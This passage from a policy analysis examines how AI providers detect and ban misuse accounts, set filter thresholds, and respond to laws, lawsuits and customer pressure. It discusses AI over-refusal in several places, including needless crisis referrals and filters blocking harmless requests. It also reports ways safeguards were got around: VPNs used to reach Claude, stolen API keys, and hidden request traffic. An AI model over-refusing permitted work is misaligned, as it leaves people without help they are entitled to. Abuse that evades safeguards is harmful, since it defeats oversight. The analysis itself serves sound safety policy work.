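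A provider can also ban an account whose own requests are harmless because it is linked to a network. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group in Russia that was developing attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic says it bans every account it can link to such an operation. This is sensible if the group could move the drone work to another of its accounts, but a mistaken link would get someone banned for a stranger's requests.

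### What it costs to watch accounts

A company that adds up evidence over months has to store something about every user, including the vast majority who have done nothing wrong. How long it keeps that data affects recall. A user who sends five requests a day builds up a history of 150 requests in 30 days and 450 in 90. If the requests were independent, recall at the same false-positive rate would be 26% with 30 days of history and 88% with 90.

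A company could protect privacy by deleting the text and keeping only a running score for each account. But a score wouldn't show that someone had asked for opposite versions of the same story, and an investigator needs the text to check whether an accusation is fair. Some services keep no data, which appeals to customers with confidential work. The operators of the chikungunya researchers' platform used such a service to hide what their users were asking.

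Even a good detector makes many false accusations. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts with 400 independent requests each, and 1,000 of the accounts belong to covert operations. A detector that catches 82% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones would flag 820 covert accounts and about 100,000 honest ones. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 8 in a million honest accounts. Reaching that rate while still catching 82% of the covert accounts would take about 680 requests per account. At higher false-positive rates, a flag can justify reviewing an account but not banning it.

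Heavy users are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. If a company flags an account whenever any single request trips a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest person who sends 10 requests has a 1% chance of being flagged, and one who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. A rule that accounts for the number of requests avoids that mistake, but it doesn't protect translators, importers or advertising agencies whose honest daily work resembles that of an influence or fraud operation.

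Sometimes the account's owner is a victim. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers and mixed the requests in with the customers' own traffic. Any score for those accounts would have counted the hacktivist's requests against the customers.

Finally, as in the biology cases, a ban comes late and the person may return. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try to return, and has built detectors for the operation's habits. It can also require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve. These checks give honest users a chance to clear themselves before a ban, but they are hard on people with good reasons to stay anonymous. For example, Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an Iranian dissident would have to disguise their location with a VPN, as Iranian state propagandists did to reach Claude.

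Per-request refusals still help with the most extreme requests. Claude refused to help the operator in the Central African Republic name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator used claims from anonymous sources instead.

### How much harm gets through

Researchers rate the reach of influence operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, where 1 means the content stays within one community on one platform. The table gives the companies' own ratings.

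| Operation | Reported by | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets in batches of 50 | Anthropic | 1 |
| Chinese comments on American technology policy | OpenAI | 1 |
| The French agency's 70 news sites | Anthropic | 2 |
| Promotion of the Burke Institute | OpenAI | Low 3 |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | 4 |
| Iranian articles under invented journalists' names | OpenAI | 4 |
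| A Russian-run think tank in Latin America | OpenAI | 5 |

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described its first high-impact cases, the last two in the table. The operations OpenAI had exposed before then appeared to have achieved very little. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during protests in Bolivia, the Russian group released a fake recording about an imminent water shut-off in La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen real news outlets, though many of the articles drew few comments.

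The scale measures how far content spreads, so even a score of 5 doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind. A perfect filter also wouldn't have prevented everything in these cases. The Russian think tank's local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, seem to have produced most of its original content. The radio station in the Central African Republic began broadcasting long before anyone there could use Claude.

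Anthropic published its most notable cases, so typical misuse probably reaches fewer people than those cases did, but undiscovered operations have no rating. A quiet effort to influence a few officials is probably less likely to attract fact-checkers than a false story that reaches millions.

Fraud can do serious damage with a much smaller audience. The Cambodian network may have dealt with only hundreds of targets, but its members wrote of individual victims losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't verify those losses, and Anthropic gives no figure for what the 25,000 people on the dating apps spent.

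## Who bears the cost of each error: law, customers and competition

The people the Cambodian network defrauded had no contract with OpenAI, and their losses never appeared in its accounts. But if a filter mistakes an honest translator for a scammer, the translator may cancel a subscription, and OpenAI loses that money. The cost rule sets the threshold by comparing the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm, so the threshold depends on whose harm the operator counts.

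### Three cost ratios for one filter

Society's cost ratio compares the total harm from a miss with the total harm from a false alarm, no matter who suffers it. The operator's ratio includes the company's own losses, such as lost customers, fines, damages and bad press, and includes other people's losses only as far as its staff care about them. An honest user's ratio includes only that user's own losses.

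In an invented example, one request in 1,000 asks for help with a fraud, and the separation is 2.1, as in the diffuse case. Each miss costs the fraud's victims $1,000. Each false alarm costs the user $1 in lost time and the company $1 in lost business. If nobody traces the fraud to the chatbot, a miss costs the company $10 on average. If misses bring lawsuits and headlines, each one costs the company $10,000, ten times what the victims lost.

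| Whose costs set the threshold | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold for L | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $1,000 | $2 | 2 | 8% | 76% |
| The company's, if misses go unnoticed | $10 | $1 | 100 | 0.06% | 13% |
| The company's, if misses bring lawsuits | $10,000 | $1 | 0.1 | 52% | 98% |

Every row uses the same classifier. Without a filter, fraud would cost society $1 million per million requests. The first threshold cuts the total cost of both errors to about $400,000, while the lax threshold cuts it only to $875,000. The strict threshold costs more than having no filter, about $1.05 million, because it refuses more than half of all honest requests.

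If the company had to pay exactly what each victim lost, its filter would still be slightly too strict. The company bears only half the cost of a false alarm, so a miss would cost it 1,000 times as much as a false alarm instead of 500 times, and it would block 15% of harmless requests instead of 8%. To reach society's threshold, the company would have to pay either $500 per miss or the full cost of both kinds of error.

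Honest users would choose no filter for their own requests, though they benefit from a filter on everyone else's. Requests about suicide are an exception. Both a miss and a clumsy false alarm hurt the user, so the user weighs the two errors much more as society does.

### What the law adds to the cost of a miss

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deal mainly with very large harms. California's SB 243 covers suicide and self-harm on companion chatbots.

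| Law | Status in December 2026 | Duty that affects filters | Who enforces it, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; report serious incidents within 15 days | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each further violation |
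| SB 243 | In force since January; annual reports start in July 2027 | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | European Commission can impose fines since August | Assess and reduce risks from weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, among others | Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

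None of these laws limits how many harmful requests a filter may miss or how many harmless ones it may refuse. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Large developers must describe how they reduce such risks and how they use outsiders to test their safeguards. The state can fine a company that breaks its own plan.

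This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that promises 99% recall risks a fine if it achieves 95%, but it can mostly avoid that risk by promising only "appropriate safeguards". The RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which leaves less room for vagueness.

Both states also define incidents mostly by harm that has already happened. Anthropic's contractor platforms went eleven months without blocking classifiers, but this led to no known injury, so the company probably wouldn't have had to report it as an incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 also did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident that year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the omission was a mistake.

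A $1 million fine adds almost nothing to the cost of missing a request that might contribute to a pandemic. The European penalty of 3% of turnover is larger, at $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. But no penalty can take more than the company has. If a company worth $1 trillion contributes to a pandemic that costs $20 trillion, its owners can lose at most a twentieth of that amount. The economist Steven Shavell called this gap the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

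Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that SB 243 requires operators to report how many suicide-related crisis referrals they issued in a year, and that the state will publish data from the reports. The total combines correct referrals with unnecessary ones, so it can't be used to calculate either error rate. ChatGPT's needless crisis referrals in answers about ADHD would count the same as referrals that a suicidal teenager needed.

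An earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have required independent audits and a count of the times a chatbot itself brought up suicide, which would at least have measured a failure. In September 2026, California adopted SB 1119, which requires audits for products used by children. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it the only American law to require them for companion chatbots. Children who suffer actual harm from a violation can also sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

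All these rules raise the cost of missing a harmful request, and none compensates a chemist whose request is wrongly refused. They therefore push companies towards stricter filters, even where the filters are already too strict.

### Lawsuits over what chatbots said

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and that OpenAI faces dozens of private suits.

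OpenAI answered that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry. OpenAI is right that some misses are unavoidable, but this doesn't settle whether it chose a reasonable threshold or described its product honestly.

States are suing OpenAI under consumer protection law. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults. A company can reduce its exposure to a deception claim by promising less safety in its advertising, without changing its filter.

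Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which is 18,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. AI companies may therefore face the most legal pressure over self-harm, although a successful biological attack could kill far more people.

Doctors' experience suggests how companies might respond to the threat of lawsuits. In a 2005 survey by Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 specialists in Pennsylvania said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Doctors who want the law changed may exaggerate this, but hospital records also support it. In 1996, Kessler and McClellan found that direct state limits on malpractice liability reduced spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, without substantial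 effects on deaths or complications. A chatbot company can protect itself in a similar way by adding a helpline to its reply to every sad message.

### What refusals do to customers

Companies can see how many subscribers cancel after a refusal, but very little of this evidence is public. The best published measurement relies on the fact that a chatbot can refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did next in two large collections of chat logs, using only prompts with some sign of risk.

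In seven of the thirteen combinations of model and dataset that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal cut the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and smallest for GPT-4o. The other six combinations showed no clear effect. One of those six estimates was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who retried the refused request.

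These figures cover older models and follow each user for only one conversation, so they don't show how many customers left for good. They also count attackers who give up the same as honest users who do, although the operator wants attackers to give up. Kireyev also cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Models won 36% of comparisons normally but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds, though voters' irritation doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong.

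Kireyev points out that businesses that build apps on another company's model lose customers when it refuses harmless requests, but can't adjust its refusals. The model's developer therefore bears only part of the commercial cost of a false alarm, so it has less reason to loosen the filter.

### When users can go elsewhere

A refused user may get the same answer from a rival's model or an open-weight one. A catch then prevents less harm, and a false alarm does less damage:

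society's ratio = (harm of a miss × share of harmful users who find no substitute) / (cost of a false alarm × share of honest users who find none)

In the fraud example, suppose nine in ten fraudsters switch to another model but only half of honest users do. The ratio then falls from 500 to 100, and the filter should block 1.6% of harmless requests and catch 48% of harmful ones. If both groups were equally likely to switch, the best threshold wouldn't change, but the filter would do less good.

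Determined attackers probably switch models more often. The chikungunya researchers' platform switched after its ban. But a filter still prevents harm where no other model is a good enough substitute, at least until competitors catch up.

The company has another reason to loosen its filter, because a customer who moves to a rival may never return. If the rival serves that customer equally well, society loses little, but the company still loses the revenue. Competition can therefore make a filter more permissive than is justified when customers can get similar service elsewhere.

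SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly counter this. They exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A company can therefore justify an answer by pointing to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot, which stops two companies from each using the other as a reason to loosen their restrictions. The drawback is that a company may keep refusing to give honest users something that attackers can already download. Anthropic, by contrast, considers what other models can do when it sets its own limits in cybersecurity.

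### Complaints every day and a scandal every few years

Users complain about false alarms within minutes, but most misses go unnoticed. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and uses the hypothetical narrow filter, which refuses 500,000 harmless requests and misses 50 harmful ones each day. If 1% of refused users complain, staff receive 5,000 complaints a day. If one miss in 100,000 leads to harm that somebody traces to the chatbot, staff learn of a miss about once every five and a half years, and receive about 10 million complaints in that time.

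A manager who reacts to this evidence will keep loosening the filter until a scandal, then tighten it sharply, without much basis for either change. This filter has about a 17% chance of at least one visible disaster in any given year, so a single disaster doesn't show that the threshold is wrong. Even a filter that missed half of all harmful requests would have a 16% chance of a year without a visible disaster, so a quiet year is weak evidence that the threshold is right.

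Companies seldom explain why they move a threshold, so it is hard to confirm that they behave this way. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter after researchers complained, and Meta relaxed its searches after years of criticism over mistaken removals. Both changes fit the pattern, but both companies also had other reasons.

For suicide, the visibility of the two errors is often reversed. Few people complain about an unnecessary helpline number, but a grieving family may find the whole conversation on their relative's phone. Operators therefore have more reason to refer too many users to helplines, even before a scandal.

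An operator can correct for both distortions by planting harmful and harmless test prompts every day and reporting both sets of results to whoever sets the threshold.

### Correcting the incentives

One proposal would extend the approach of SB 53 by making companies publish error rates for each kind of harm. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes that approach as trusting companies to manage risks while governments check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

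One objection to making companies publish their filters' error rates is that they would choose flattering tests. GPT-6 Astra caught a much larger share of harmful requests in OpenAI's test than in SecureBio's, so a published figure means little unless every company uses the same test. Attackers could also learn from the figures which filter is weakest. Regulators should therefore get the weapons figures in confidence, but companies should still publish how often a chatbot wrongly refuses nurses. Any rule should require companies to report both how often their filters miss harmful requests and how often they block legitimate ones.

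Outside auditors could run the tests. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California has created a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, and that Illinois requires annual audits of major developers. California has until January 2028 to certify its verifiers.

Auditors with access to blocked traffic could measure false alarms by reading 1,000 refusals and counting the mistakes. They couldn't find misses this way, because misses are in the traffic the filter allowed. For narrow harms, misses are too rare to find by sampling that traffic, so auditors would have to submit their own test prompts. Letting auditors read conversations also harms users' privacy, though a company could limit this by asking for consent or removing names.

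It is also difficult to keep auditors independent. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that METR worked with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A levy on all large developers could pay for such work without making an auditor depend on the company under investigation. Outsiders can also measure some errors using ordinary accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did in its tests of ChatGPT.

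A right to appeal would help people who lose an account or fail a verification check, because they can supply evidence the filter never had. It would help less with a single refusal. In the example above, 5,000 appeals a day at ten minutes each would occupy about 100 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford them, but they would often see only the same ambiguous text the filter saw. Appeals also correct only false alarms, which companies already hear about, and an attacker could use them to learn what gets through.

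Finally, a safe harbour would protect a company from some lawsuits if its filter met an agreed standard. The legal protection for American providers that report suspected abuse images covers only their reports, so it encourages them to report too much. A safe harbour that covered only misses would encourage companies to loosen their filters, so the standard should limit the rates of both misses and wrongful refusals. Critics can fairly object that companies would do the minimum and that victims would go uncompensated. A law could meet the second objection by letting victims recover their actual losses while barring larger awards. If those larger awards accounted for the whole difference between $10,000 and $1,000 per miss in the fraud example, barring them would lead the company to refuse 15% of honest requests instead of 52%.
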